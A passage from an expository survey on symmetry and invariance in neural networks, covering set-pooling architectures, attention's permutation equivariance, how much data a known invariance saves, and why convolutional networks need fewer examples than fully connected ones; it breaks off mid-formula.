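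Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) avoided this growth in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*. Their φ first combines the coordinates into several weighted sums, then applies the method for single numbers to each sum. In the example, adding the two coordinates gives {0,2} for one set and {1,1} for the other. For n elements with d coordinates each, a vector of length n⁴d² always suffices. Nadav Dym and Steven Gortler showed that a much shorter vector, of length 2nd + 1, is enough. Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026) proved in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* that the length must be at least d(n − 1). The table gives the lengths for 20 elements with 20 coordinates each.

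| Length of the summed vector | Formula | n = d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough: all mixed products | $\binom{n+d}{n} - 1$ | 137,846,528,819 |
| Enough: Wang and colleagues | n⁴d² | 64,000,000 |
| Enough: Dym and Gortler | 2nd + 1 | 801 |
| Necessary: Sved and colleagues | d(n − 1) | 380 |

The lower bound took longer to prove than the one for single numbers because φ may depend on the target. If φ had to be the same for every target, different sets would need different totals, and it would follow immediately that φ needs nd coordinates. Sved and colleagues instead used the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which says that any continuous map from a sphere in k-dimensional space to a space of fewer than k dimensions sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. They built a target that is 1 on one collection of sets and 0 on another, such that any φ with too few coordinates gives the same total to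 some set from the first collection and some set from the second. The network then gives both sets the same answer, which is off by at least 1/2 for at least one of them.

These results concern the length of the vector, but Wang and colleagues left open how complicated ρ has to be. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) gives bounds on the total number of parameters when φ and ρ are ReLU networks (networks that replace negative numbers with zero) and the summed vector has length 2nd + 1.

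Summing can also fail to separate sets with nearly equal elements when φ is a ReLU network, because such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. If one piece covers the interval from 4.9 to 5.1, then φ(4.9) + φ(5.1) = 2φ(5), so the sums for {4.9, 5.1} and {5, 5} are the same. According to *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling* (2025), the problem remains even when φ reads several elements at once, but sums can separate all sets in a bounded region if their elements do not repeat. A smooth φ that returns powers of each element separates the two sets only slightly. Their sums are equal, and their sums of squares are 50.02 and 50. For {4.99, 5.01} the sum of squares is 50.0002, so changing the elements by a tenth as much changes the total by a hundredth as much. ρ has to magnify these differences, along with any noise.

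### Taking the maximum

*PointNet* (2016), a network for three-dimensional point clouds, takes the maximum instead of the sum:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma\Big(\max_i\, h(x_i)\Big),$$

where h and γ play the roles of φ and ρ, and the maximum applies to each coordinate of the vectors separately. With h(x) = (x, −x), the set {2,5,5} gives (5, −2), from which γ can calculate the range, 3.

Adding a 3 or a 4 to this set would change nothing, since neither exceeds the existing maximum in either coordinate. The same happens in the full network, where each coordinate of the pooled vector comes from one point. A limited number of critical points therefore determines the output, and losing any other point does not change it. For the objects tested, the critical points roughly traced the skeleton of the shape. Taking the maximum makes the network robust to missing points, but it also means that the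 network cannot count repeated points. It gives {2,5} and {2,5,5} the same output, although their means are 3.5 and 4. Wagstaff and colleagues proved a similar limit on the length of the vector for networks that use the maximum.

PointNet processes each point separately and then pools all of them at once, so it cannot capture local detail at different scales. *PointNet++* (2017) captures this detail by applying PointNet to small groups of neighbouring points and then to groups of those groups. *Deep Sets* was also tested on point clouds. On ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 shapes in 40 classes, it reached 90% accuracy with 5,000 points per object and 82% with 100. The best competitor in its comparison, an ensemble using a three-dimensional grid, reached 95.5%.

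### Looking at pairs

Some questions about a set concern how its elements go together. Wagstaff and colleagues give the example of judging a list of ingredients, where garlic and vanilla may each be fine but clash together. A pairwise model applies φ to two elements at a time and sums the results over all pairs. With φ(x, x′) = (x − x′)², the six ordered pairs of different elements in {2,5,5} give a total of 36, and dividing by 2 × 3² gives the variance, 2. This one sum is enough to compute the variance if the size of the set is known.

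A network can process the elements of a set singly, in pairs, in larger groups or as complete lists. Janossy pooling uses complete lists, applying an order-sensitive network to every possible ordering of the set and averaging the results, which is group averaging over all permutations. It can represent any symmetric function with a single summed number, but for ten elements it has to run the network 3,628,800 times. Averaging over a random sample of orderings takes less computation but is only approximately invariant. Even pairwise models need a lot of computation for large point clouds, because ten elements have 90 ordered pairs and a thousand have 999,000.

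### Attention without positions

Self-attention, the mechanism at the heart of transformers, also compares elements in pairs. It computes three vectors for each element, a query q, a key k and a value v, using the same weights for every element. The output for element i is a weighted average of all the values:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l}}.$$

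The weight on element j is large if its key matches the query of element i.

Reordering the elements reorders their queries, keys and values in the same way but doesn't change the vectors themselves. An element that moves from place 1 to place 3 keeps its query, which is compared with the same keys as before. Both sums in the formula run over all the elements, so the order of the elements doesn't affect them. The element therefore gets the same output in its new place, which means that self-attention is permutation-equivariant.

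In the simplest case, each element is a number that serves as its own query, key and value. The list (0,1) then gives the outputs (0.5, 0.73), and (1,0) gives (0.73, 0.5), so swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. With position information, this no longer holds. For example, if we add 0 to the first number and 1 to the second, (0,1) becomes (0,2), with outputs (1, 1.96), while (1,0) becomes (1,1), with outputs (1,1).

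Transformers for text need information about position because word order matters, but this information also allows language models to change their answers when someone reorders a list in the prompt. The Set Transformer, a version for sets, leaves out position information. Its layers are equivariant, and pooling makes the final answer invariant. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this combination as the basic design of the field.

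### What pairwise models gain

Since ρ can in principle reconstruct the set from the sum, a sum-based network can compute anything a pairwise network can, but it may need a far longer summed vector. *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Zweig and Bruna, 2022) constructs a symmetric function of N vectors with D coordinates that a pairwise network of moderate size can approximate with a single summed number. A sum-based network needs a summed vector whose length grows exponentially with the smaller of D and √N. If the vector is shorter, then however wide or deep φ and ρ are, the mean squared error is at least 1/12, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

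The construction uses the fact that multiplying the two numbers in every ordered pair from a set, then adding the products, gives the square of the set's sum. For {2,5}, the pairs (2,2), (2,5), (5,2) and (5,5) give 4 + 10 + 10 + 25 = 49, which is 7². The hard function combines exponentially many such squares, each from a different mixed product of coordinates. A pairwise network computes them all with one formula for φ, whereas a sum-based network needs separate sums.

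The theorem applies to networks with complex-number inputs and analytic activations, which are smooth enough to equal a power series, as the exponential function does. This excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Zweig and Bruna conjectured that the result would hold without this restriction. Wang and colleagues then showed that a vector of polynomial length is always enough for continuous functions, so there is no exponential gap in its length. A large gap could still remain in the size of ρ.

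The practical advantage of pairwise models probably has more to do with training. Zweig and Bruna cite experiments on point clouds and in quantum chemistry in which attention did better than sums. One suggested explanation, reported by Wagstaff and colleagues, is that a sum-based network has to learn in ρ all the relations between elements that a pairwise network receives directly. It is unknown whether gradient descent can learn Zweig and Bruna's hard function, even with a pairwise network.

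### Sets larger than those in training

A sum or an average accepts any number of elements, so people often train a network on small sets and apply it to larger ones. Zaheer and colleagues did this in 2017 with the task of adding digits. They trained on 100,000 sets of at most 10 digits and tested on sets of 5 to 100. In a harder version, the digits were handwritten images and the test sets contained up to 50. The training labels gave only each set's total, not the value of each digit. Their network, Deep Sets, remained accurate on far larger sets than LSTM and GRU networks of similar size, which read the digits one after another. On images, its remaining errors were about as many as misread digits would cause. If a network misreads 1% of images, about 40% of sets of 50 contain at least one misread digit.

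The task suits the architecture unusually well, because φ only has to output the value of each digit and the network then adds those values. Summing can work badly when the target does not grow with the set. If the target is an average, for example, larger sets give ρ much larger inputs than it received in training. Zweig and Bruna (2021), in *A Functional Perspective on Learning Symmetric Functions with Neural Networks*, trained networks on sets of four vectors and found that those using sums failed at other set sizes, while those using averages could generalise.

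A network that only averages must give the same answer for {2,5} and {2,2,5,5}, because they contain the same values in the same proportions. Their second-largest elements are 2 and 5, so its answer for one of them is wrong by at least 1.5. Zweig and Bruna's general condition is that the function must depend continuously on the proportions of the values in the set, and on nothing else. The mean meets this condition, but the maximum doesn't. In a set of one 1 and many 0s, the share of the 1 shrinks towards zero as the set grows, while the maximum stays at 1. A smooth approximation of the maximum works up to any chosen set size but not for all sizes at once. In line with the theory, networks in the experiments generalised very badly on the second-largest element, and better on the smooth maximum than on the true one.

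They also trained networks to estimate the mean of a distribution from sets of 20 samples, about a fifth of which came from a contaminating source. The best network's mean squared error was 0.131 on new sets of 20, against 0.153 for the ordinary average and 0.138 for the geometric median, a standard robust estimator. On sets of 40, the network (0.076) and the geometric median (0.077) were about equal.

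Recent systems still use the same design. In *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026), one network turns a handful of samples from a distribution into a vector, and a second network generates new samples from that vector. The first network may be a Deep Sets model or a Set Transformer, and it uses a mean so that the vector does not depend on the number of samples. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) describes other current work on sets whose elements come from biology, chemistry and materials science.

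Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, calculated how much data a learner needs to generalise to larger sets. They describe the target as a weighted combination of patterns, such as the average of a feature or an interaction among three elements, and assume that the true weights are the same at every set size. The learner estimates the weights from n examples of one size and reuses them for larger sets. The result depends on how quickly patterns lose importance as they become more complex.

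Suppose the elements are single numbers and the patterns above order k account for a share of the target that shrinks like 1/k. For sets of a fixed size d, the squared error falls like n<sup>−1/(1+d)</sup> with n examples, so for sets of two numbers it takes 8 times as many examples to halve the error. The error guaranteed for sets of all sizes falls only like 1/(log n)². Starting from a million examples, halving it takes about 300 million, and halving it again takes a trillion. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that no other architecture or training method can improve on this rate for the whole class of such targets.

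The rate is slow because there are so many patterns. There are 51 independent symmetric polynomials of degree 100 in two variables, but 190,569,292 in a hundred or more variables. If the complex patterns fade exponentially, fast enough to outweigh this growth, the error falls almost as quickly as 1/n.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. If the weights are identical at every set size, the error at any larger size equals the error at the training size, so the slow rate comes from requiring a bound that holds however large the sets in the training data are. The fixed-size formula also gives a slow rate for large sets. With 100 numbers per set, halving the error would take 2<sup>101</sup> times as much data. In real tasks the weights may also differ between sizes, which would add an error that no amount of data at one size can remove.

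### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The numbering of the nodes is as arbitrary as the order of a set, so graph neural networks apply the methods for sets at every node. Each node pools its neighbours' vectors with a sum, mean or maximum and uses the result to update its own vector, with the same weights at all nodes. As Zweig and Bruna note in their 2022 paper, stacking Deep Sets' equivariant layers produces a standard graph network in which every node is linked to every other, while pairwise models correspond to graph networks that can also read information attached to the links. Wang and colleagues point out that anything that takes more computation than sums is often impractical on large graphs. In Tahmasebi and Weber's theory, generalising to larger graphs is also harder than generalising to larger sets, because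 graphs contain many more distinct patterns. To reach an error of about 1/n, the share of patterns above order k must shrink faster than e<sup>−k</sup> for graphs, but only faster than e<sup>−√k</sup> for sets of single numbers.

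## How much data does a known invariance save?

There are 2<sup>2<sup>k</sup></sup> functions that answer yes or no to every string of k binary digits. Only 2<sup>k+1</sup> of them are symmetric, because a symmetric function needs one answer for each possible number of 1s, from 0 to k. For twenty digits, about two million functions are symmetric, while the total number of functions is 315,653 digits long. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) uses this count to illustrate why an invariant learner can learn from fewer examples.

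### Counting the answers to learn

An example with a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information, so a learner needs at least N examples to identify one function among 2<sup>N</sup>. With k = 20 binary inputs, a learner that assumes nothing has to learn 1,048,576 separate answers, while one that assumes permutation invariance has to learn 21.

For cyclic shifts, the number of answers is the number of orbits. By Burnside's lemma, this equals the average, over all the shifts, of the number of inputs each shift leaves unchanged. The shift by zero places leaves all 1,048,576 strings unchanged. The shift by ten places leaves only the 1,024 strings whose two halves match, and the counts for the other 18 shifts add up to 160. The total is 1,049,760, and dividing by the 20 shifts gives 52,488 orbits.

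Random examples often fall in an orbit that the learner has already seen, so it needs more examples than there are orbits. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of noiseless random examples needed to determine the answer for 98% of all strings.

| The learner assumes | Answers to learn | Examples for 98% of strings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,048,576 | 4,100,000 |
| Shift invariance | 52,488 | 205,000 |
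| Permutation invariance | 21 | 86 |

Shift invariance reduces the data needed by a factor of 20, the size of its group, while permutation invariance reduces it by a factor of almost 50,000, far less than the size of its group. Twenty digits have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> permutations, vastly more than the number of strings, so no saving could be that large. The smallest orbits also contribute little to the average error. Only one string in a million consists entirely of 0s, so never having seen it barely raises a learner's average error.

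These savings require the test to include the shifted or reordered strings. If every string in training and test is sorted, with its 0s before its 1s, only 21 different strings occur. A learner that assumes no symmetry then has 21 answers to learn, the same number as a symmetric learner.

Lyle and colleagues connect the count to a PAC-Bayes bound, which is a guarantee on test error. The bound depends on the training error and on how far training moves the learner from its starting point, measured in bits. A smaller movement gives a tighter bound. Their simplest learner picks a function at random from all those that fit the training data. After 1,000 different strings, it has moved 1,000 bits if it started from all functions, but at most 21 bits if it started from the symmetric ones.

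They then computed the bound for networks that classify point clouds of household objects into ten categories. One network took the maximum over all points, as PointNet does. Another replaced this pooling step with a fully connected layer, and a third was invariant to only some permutations of the points.

| | Training error | Test error | Guaranteed test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.2% | 65% | 175% |
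| Partly invariant | 17.2% | 24.8% | 67% |
| Fully invariant | 24.0% | 24.5% | 53% |

A guarantee that the error is at most 175% is worthless, since no error can exceed 100%. The fully connected network fitted the training data almost perfectly but misclassified most new objects, while the invariant network did about equally well on the training data and new objects. Partial invariance was almost as good as full invariance on the test data, although their guarantees differ.

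### Counting patterns instead of inputs

Photographs almost never recur exactly, even in shifted form, so a learner cannot rely on seeing an example from every orbit. Besides the invariance, it must assume that the target function is simple in some way. Kernel regression with a standard kernel favours low-degree polynomials, which makes it possible to calculate how much data an invariance saves.

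Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, study inputs of d numbers, which in one version are random lists of +1s and −1s. Every function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of entries at different positions, such as x₁, x₁x₃ or x₂x₅x₉, because the square of any entry is 1. The number of factors in a product is its degree.

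A list of 1,024 entries has 178,433,024 products of three different entries, and an arbitrary function can give each one its own weight. A shift-invariant function has to give x₁x₂x₄ the same weight as x₂x₃x₅, x₃x₄x₆ and every other shifted copy. The products therefore form groups of 1,024 that share a weight, which leaves 174,251 weights to learn.

Mei and colleagues say that a group has degeneracy α if invariance reduces the number of independent polynomials at each degree by a factor proportional to d<sup>α</sup>. Cyclic shifts have α = 1, both for one-dimensional lists and for images shifted in two directions. For groups with α of at most 1, they proved that the number n of examples needed to learn an invariant polynomial of degree ℓ falls from

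$$n \gg d^{\,\ell} \quad \text{to} \quad n \gg d^{\,\ell-\alpha},$$

where ≫ means "much larger than". With d = 1,024, ℓ = 3 and α = 1, the threshold falls from about 1.07 billion examples to about 1.05 million. These are orders of magnitude, since the theorem describes how the requirement grows with d.

A standard kernel gives equal weight to all polynomials of the same degree and less weight to higher degrees. Kernel regression therefore learns the target degree by degree, and it learns each degree once there are clearly more examples than independent polynomials of that degree. Averaging the kernel over the group keeps the weight of each degree but removes every polynomial that isn't invariant. This leaves fewer polynomials to learn at each degree, so the regression can reach a higher degree with the same data.

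For example, suppose the inputs are lists of 1,024 entries and there are 33,000 training examples, which is far more than 1,024 but far fewer than 1,024². A standard kernel would learn only the linear part of the target, while a shift-invariant kernel would also learn the quadratic part. The quadratic part of a shift-invariant function depends only on how strongly entries a given distance apart agree, and there are 512 possible distances, compared with 523,776 pairs of entries. Neither kernel would learn any of the cubic part, and each kernel's remaining error would be the size of the part of the target above the highest degree it has learned.

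The saving can be smaller than the group size |G|, although the two are equal in these examples because d is also the number of shifts. Mei and colleagues consider continuous signals that are made of d basic waves and can shift by any distance. The group is then infinite, but the saving is still only a factor of d. If the target for an image of √d by √d pixels ignores horizontal shifts only, the saving is a factor of √d, or 32 for an image with 1,024 pixels.

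In their random-feature model, a two-layer network with fixed random weights in its first layer, invariance also reduces the number of units needed by the same factor of d<sup>α</sup> when the network is small and data are plentiful. The filters in this model are as wide as the input, so the savings come from weight sharing, not from locality.

### Averaging before or after training

Training a standard kernel and then averaging its predictions over all shifts of a new input makes the predictions invariant. This can't increase the average error when the inputs are equally likely in every position, but Mei and colleagues proved that it hardly helps. With 33,000 examples in the case above, the standard kernel has learned the linear part of the target but almost none of the quadratic part, and averaging its predictions can't supply what is missing. Averaging the kernel over all shifts before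 the regression does recover the quadratic part. Training the standard kernel on every shifted copy of every example gives exactly the same predictions as averaging the kernel.

Linear models show that averaging afterwards can also be very effective. Bryn Elesedy and Sheheryar Zaidi proved in 2021 that a linear model gains a strictly positive amount from invariance when the target is invariant. Suppose the inputs are d independent, normally distributed numbers, and ordinary least squares fits d weights to n noisy examples. The expected error on new inputs, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

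$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1},$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is larger than d + 1. A shift-invariant linear function has the same weight at every position. Averaging the fitted function over all shifts replaces its d weights by their mean, in which most of the random errors cancel, and this divides the expected error by d. With 20 inputs and 121 examples, the error falls from 0.2σ² to 0.01σ².

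In this case there are enough examples to estimate every weight, so the error comes entirely from noise, which averaging reduces. In the kernel example, the error comes from a part of the target that the regression has not learned. In the linear case, fitting one shared weight from the start is better still, reaching an error of 0.01σ² with 102 examples, while ordinary least squares without averaging needs 2,021.

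### Tests on polynomials and shifted digits

Mei and colleagues tested their theory on inputs of d = 30 numbers with three shift-invariant targets: the sum of the entries, the sum of the products of neighbouring entries, and the sum of the products of three consecutive entries. The standard kernel corresponded to a very wide fully connected network with five layers. Its error dropped when the number of examples reached the order of d, d² and d³ respectively (30, 900 and 27,000). With the shift-averaged kernel, the error dropped one power of d earlier for each target, at the order of a constant, d and d² examples.

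They also used MNIST's handwritten digits, moving every image by a random cyclic shift in two directions. The shift-averaged kernel reached the same error as the standard one with far fewer images. To estimate how many fewer, they fitted curves of the same shape to the errors of both kernels and measured the horizontal distance between the curves.

The theory predicts a saving that depends on the images' effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. This is smaller than their 784 pixels because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so broad, slowly changing patterns account for most of the differences between images. Mei and colleagues varied the effective dimension by keeping the strongest 20, 70, 120, 200, 400 or all 784 frequencies in each image. The measured saving at first grew in proportion to the number of frequencies and then levelled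 off, as expected if the later frequencies add little variation. Natural photographs also vary more in broad patterns than in fine detail, so the number of pixels probably overstates what shift invariance would save on them.

### When the saving reaches the size of the group

Bietti and colleagues keep the number of dimensions fixed and let the number of examples grow without limit. Kernel regression can then eventually learn polynomials of any degree, and the saving depends on what happens at high degrees. They prove that the error of the invariant kernel behaves as if there were n/ν examples instead of n. The factor ν starts at or below 1 and falls towards 1/|G| as n grows, so in the limit each example counts as |G| examples.

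The limit comes from a formula for the fraction of polynomials of a given degree that are invariant. Like the count of string orbits, this fraction is an average over all transformations in the group. The transformation that changes nothing contributes 1, and every other transformation's contribution shrinks towards zero as the degree increases, so the average approaches 1/|G|.

The table counts the independent polynomials for inputs on a sphere in 20 dimensions, leaving out those that reduce to a lower degree on the sphere.

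| Degree | All | Shift-invariant | Permutation-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 209 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,520 | 76 | 2 |
| 10 | 17,809,935 | 890,562 | 20 |

For shifts, the ratio of the first count to the second is about 20, the size of the group, at every degree. For permutations, it is 20 at degree 1, 209 at degree 2, 760 at degree 3 and about 890,000 at degree 10. The ratio cannot exceed the total number of polynomials of a given degree, which at low degrees is far smaller than the 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> permutations. It comes within a factor of two of the group's size only above about degree 2,400, where around 10<sup>27</sup> permutation-invariant polynomials remain, too many to learn from any dataset.

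This is why the two theories give different savings for permutations. Mei and colleagues study high-dimensional inputs with only enough data for low degrees, where the saving can't exceed a power of d. Their theorems don't cover the group of all permutations, because no single α fits a ratio that grows with the degree. Bietti and colleagues' factor of |G| can be exponentially large in d, but realistic amounts of data may never approach that limit. For cyclic shifts, the two theories agree on a factor of d.

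### What invariance leaves unsolved

Even the full factor of |G| can be worth little if the target is complicated. Suppose all we know about it, apart from the invariance, is that its value changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. In Bietti and colleagues' bound, the squared error then shrinks like

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{n}\right)^{2/(d+1)}.$$

In 20 dimensions, halving this error takes about 1,450 times as much data, with or without invariance. A 20-fold data saving from invariance to cyclic shifts lowers the error by about 25% for the same amount of data. If permutation invariance could achieve its full saving, a factor of 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, the error would be 56 times lower. In 1,024 dimensions, the full 1,024-fold saving from invariance to cyclic shifts lowers the error by only about 1.3%.

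Invariance multiplies the effective number of examples but doesn't change the exponent that sets how fast error falls as examples are added, and that exponent worsens as the dimension grows. Bietti and colleagues also showed that, under their assumptions, no method can gain more than a factor of |G| in effective examples in the limit of many examples. Successful learning from images must therefore rely on more than shift invariance, for example on targets that are much smoother or that depend on small neighbourhoods.

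Bietti and colleagues extend their result to targets that are stable, rather than exactly invariant, under a set of transformations such as small deformations of an image. The set need not form a group, and the saving depends on how many transformations it contains.

In 2023, Behrooz Tahmasebi and Stefanie Jegelka derived the exact saving for kernel regression on a broad class of curved spaces, using geometry instead of counting polynomials. A finite group divides the input space into |G| matching regions. Invariance lets a learner move every example into one region, which in effect multiplies the number of examples by |G|. A continuous group, such as shifts by any distance, merges whole curves or surfaces of inputs into single points, which lowers the dimension of the problem and therefore improves the exponent. This gain also requires enough data. With less data, the saving for continuous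 shifts of band-limited signals is the factor of d that Mei and colleagues found.

### Saving units rather than examples

The results so far rely on fixed kernels or linear models, and all assume that inputs are equally likely in every position. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) instead studies two-layer networks whose weights are all trainable, and allows any distribution of inputs. The target functions, called Barron functions, are those that an infinitely wide two-layer network can represent with weights of limited size.

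A network with m units can approximate such a target by drawing m units at random from the infinite network and averaging them. The squared error is at most a constant divided by m, as with any average of random samples. Yang and Zhu make the network invariant by averaging each unit over the group. This multiplies the error bound by a factor δ between about 1/|G| and 1.

How small δ is depends on whether a unit responds to an input and to its transformed copies at the same time. For example, the input could be a single number x between −1 and 1, and the group could contain only the reflection x → −x and the identity. A unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1) outputs 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so its mean square over the two points is 1/2. Averaging it with the reflected unit gives 1/2 at both points, so the mean square falls to 1/4. Averaging has halved the mean square, so δ is about 1/2, or 1/|G|.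 A unit that responds equally to x and −x would not change, and δ would be 1.

For permutations, δ can fall anywhere in its range. Suppose each unit responds only within a small cube of the input space. If the coordinates of the cube's position all differ, its d! reordered copies don't overlap, and δ is about 1/d!. If the coordinates are all equal, every reordering leaves the cube where it was, and δ is about 1.

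The factor δ applies to the number of units, and Yang and Zhu found no corresponding saving in examples. The part of their bound that depends on the amount of data shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples, with the same constant whether or not the network is invariant. They note that a saving related to |G| might be provable under stronger assumptions about the inputs. Some such assumption is necessary because invariance does not reduce the number of answers to learn when the inputs never include two members of the same orbit, as with the sorted strings.

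### An attempt to measure the factor

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tried to test the predicted factor of |G| in ordinary trained networks, using rotations rather than shifts. Each input is a point in a ring around the origin, and its label depends only on its angle. Going around the circle, the label alternates between yes and no, with n regions of each kind. Rotating a point by any multiple of 360/n degrees therefore never changes its true label, and these rotations form a group of size n. Adly used values of n from 1 to 12 and added 5% label noise.

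All the networks had the same 1,185 weights. The invariant version passed n rotated copies of each point through the network and averaged the outputs. A control version did the same with rotation steps 0.7 times the correct size. The table gives the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. Adly tried only sizes that doubled from 50 to 6,400.

| n | Right rotations | No averaging | Wrong rotations |
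|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached |

More petals make the task harder for every network, so even the invariant one needs more data as n grows. Adly therefore divided the second column of training-set sizes by the first. If invariance saves a factor of n, this ratio should double whenever n doubles, giving a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was 1.28, and at n = 12 the ratio was 16 rather than the predicted 12. A penalty on large weights, which Adly tuned to restrict the network about as much as averaging does, gave a slope of −0.04, so a general restriction did not produce the saving.

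The invariance saves data but not computation. The invariant network has to process n copies of every point, so if it needs n times fewer examples, training takes about the same amount of computation.

For n between 3 and 8, a network that averaged over the wrong rotations needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as one without averaging. At n = 4, a point in the middle of a petal has two copies with its own label and two with the opposite label, so the average mixes inputs that the network should distinguish. In the abstract, Adly cites an interval of 0.79 to 3.26 to support the claim that averaging over the wrong rotations is worse than no averaging, but that interval compares the wrong rotations with the right ones. The direct comparison with no averaging gives a slope of −0.77 with an interval from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero and so doesn't establish the claim. The counts in the table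 are better evidence for it.

Adly estimated the uncertainty in the slope of 1.28 with the bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate many times from randomly resampled data to see how much it varies. Resampling only the seven values of n gives an interval from 0.92 to 2.05. This treats every training-set size in the table as exact, although another five runs might have given a different size. A stricter bootstrap that also resamples the runs gives an interval from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero.

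Adly prints this second interval next to the estimate of 1.28, but the interval comes from a smaller repeat of the experiment with new random seeds, in which the slope was only about 0.5. At n = 12 in the repeat, the invariant network needed 1,600 examples and the network without averaging needed 3,200, a ratio of 2 instead of 16. The slope also fell from 0.96 to 0.14 when the target accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. A third run used more closely spaced training-set sizes but only three values of n, and its slope was −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71.

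Adly describes the study as exploratory. Adly originally planned to look at how the invariant network's own data requirement changed with n, and switched to the ratio only after seeing that the requirement rose. No outside registry recorded the plan in advance. In both of the larger runs, the right rotations saved data for every n from 4 upwards, but the results of the two runs differ too much to show whether the saving grows in proportion to the size of the group.

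## Why do fully connected networks need more data than convolutional ones?

A wide enough fully connected network can compute everything a convolutional network computes. Its weights need only be zero for connections outside the filter and equal wherever the convolution would share them. The gap between the two on images must therefore come from which of the many functions that fit the examples gradient descent finds, rather than from which functions the networks can represent.

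The gap is hard to prove because classical lower bounds on the number of examples do not depend on how a learner searches for a solution, and a learner free to use any method could run a convolutional network inside the fully connected one. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) got round this in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* by using a symmetry of the training procedure, building on a 2004 paper by Andrew Ng about logistic regression.

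### Training on rotated inputs

The symmetry concerns rotations of the list of input numbers, not of the picture. A 32 by 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A rotation replaces each number with a weighted mixture of all of them, while preserving the length of every input and the angle between any two. (Reflections count as rotations here.) After a typical rotation, a photograph looks like static.

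In this small example, rotating the training and test inputs together doesn't change the prediction that gradient descent produces. A single unit predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts with both weights at zero. Its one training example is the input (3, 4) with the answer 1. If the loss is half the squared error, a gradient step of size 0.02 moves the weights to 0.02 × (3, 4) = (0.06, 0.08), so the prediction for a test input (1, 0) is 0.06. Rotating both inputs turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) and (1, 0) into (0.6, −0.8). The same step then gives the weights (0.1, 0), and the prediction for the rotated test input is again 0.06.

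Deep networks behave in the same way. The update to each first-layer unit is a weighted sum of training inputs, so rotating the inputs rotates the update. If we also rotate the first-layer starting weights, every first-layer unit gives the same outputs as before at every step, so the later layers receive the same inputs. When the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution, the rotated weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. Rotating all the training and test inputs therefore doesn't change the probabilities of a fully connected network's predictions over random starts, whatever its width, depth or length of training.

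This indifference to rotation increases the number of examples a learner needs. If it can learn a task from n examples, it can also learn every rotated version of that task from n examples. The rotated versions may be far more varied than the task itself, and the learner needs enough examples to tell them apart, even if only one of them ever occurs.

Li and colleagues begin with a simple case. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Suppose d is 1,000 and the learner has 400 examples. In at least 60% of test inputs, the non-zero number is then in a position where it never appeared in training, such as position 7. Reversing the sign of the seventh number is a reflection that leaves every training example unchanged but turns a test input with a 1 in position 7 into one with a −1 there, which has the opposite label.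 A fully connected network trained by gradient descent is equally likely to give a particular answer to either input, so it is right only half the time on such inputs, and its total error is at least 30%. With up to d/2 examples, the error is always at least 25%. A convolutional network with a filter of width one and a sum over positions only has to learn the sign of one weight, which it can do from a single example.

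### A task that needs d² examples

The main result uses inputs of 2d independent Gaussian numbers. Call the first half a and the second half b. The label says which half has the larger sum of squares:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}\big(\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2\big).$$

For inputs of dimension d, a fully connected network trained by gradient descent needs on the order of d² examples to get its error below a certain constant, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d.

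The d² comes from the number of angles needed to specify a rotated version of the task. The rotation u = (a + b)/√2, v = (a − b)/√2 turns the difference of squares into 2u·v. Rotating v alone then gives the label sign(u·Uv), where U can be any rotation in d dimensions. A fully connected network that can learn the original task can learn this one for every U, and specifying U takes d(d − 1)/2 angles. For inputs of 3,072 numbers, d is 1,536 and there are 1,178,880 angles. Since a label carries at most one bit, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of angles. The convolutional network can square every entry with one shared filter and add up the squares in each half, so it only has to learn how to weight the two totals.

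Ng's argument shows that for each training method, some rotated version of a task is hard. But that version might be easy for another method, perhaps one with a different learning-rate schedule. Because the distribution of Gaussian inputs is the same after every rotation, the single task above is hard for every method with the symmetry.

A regression version gives exact numbers. The target is a weighted sum of the squares of d Gaussian inputs, with unknown weights, and the learner sees its value without noise. The rotated versions include every weighted sum of squares and products of two inputs, which has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients. Li and colleagues prove that a rotation-indifferent learner needs at least

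$$\frac{d(d+3)}{2}\,(1-\varepsilon) - 1$$

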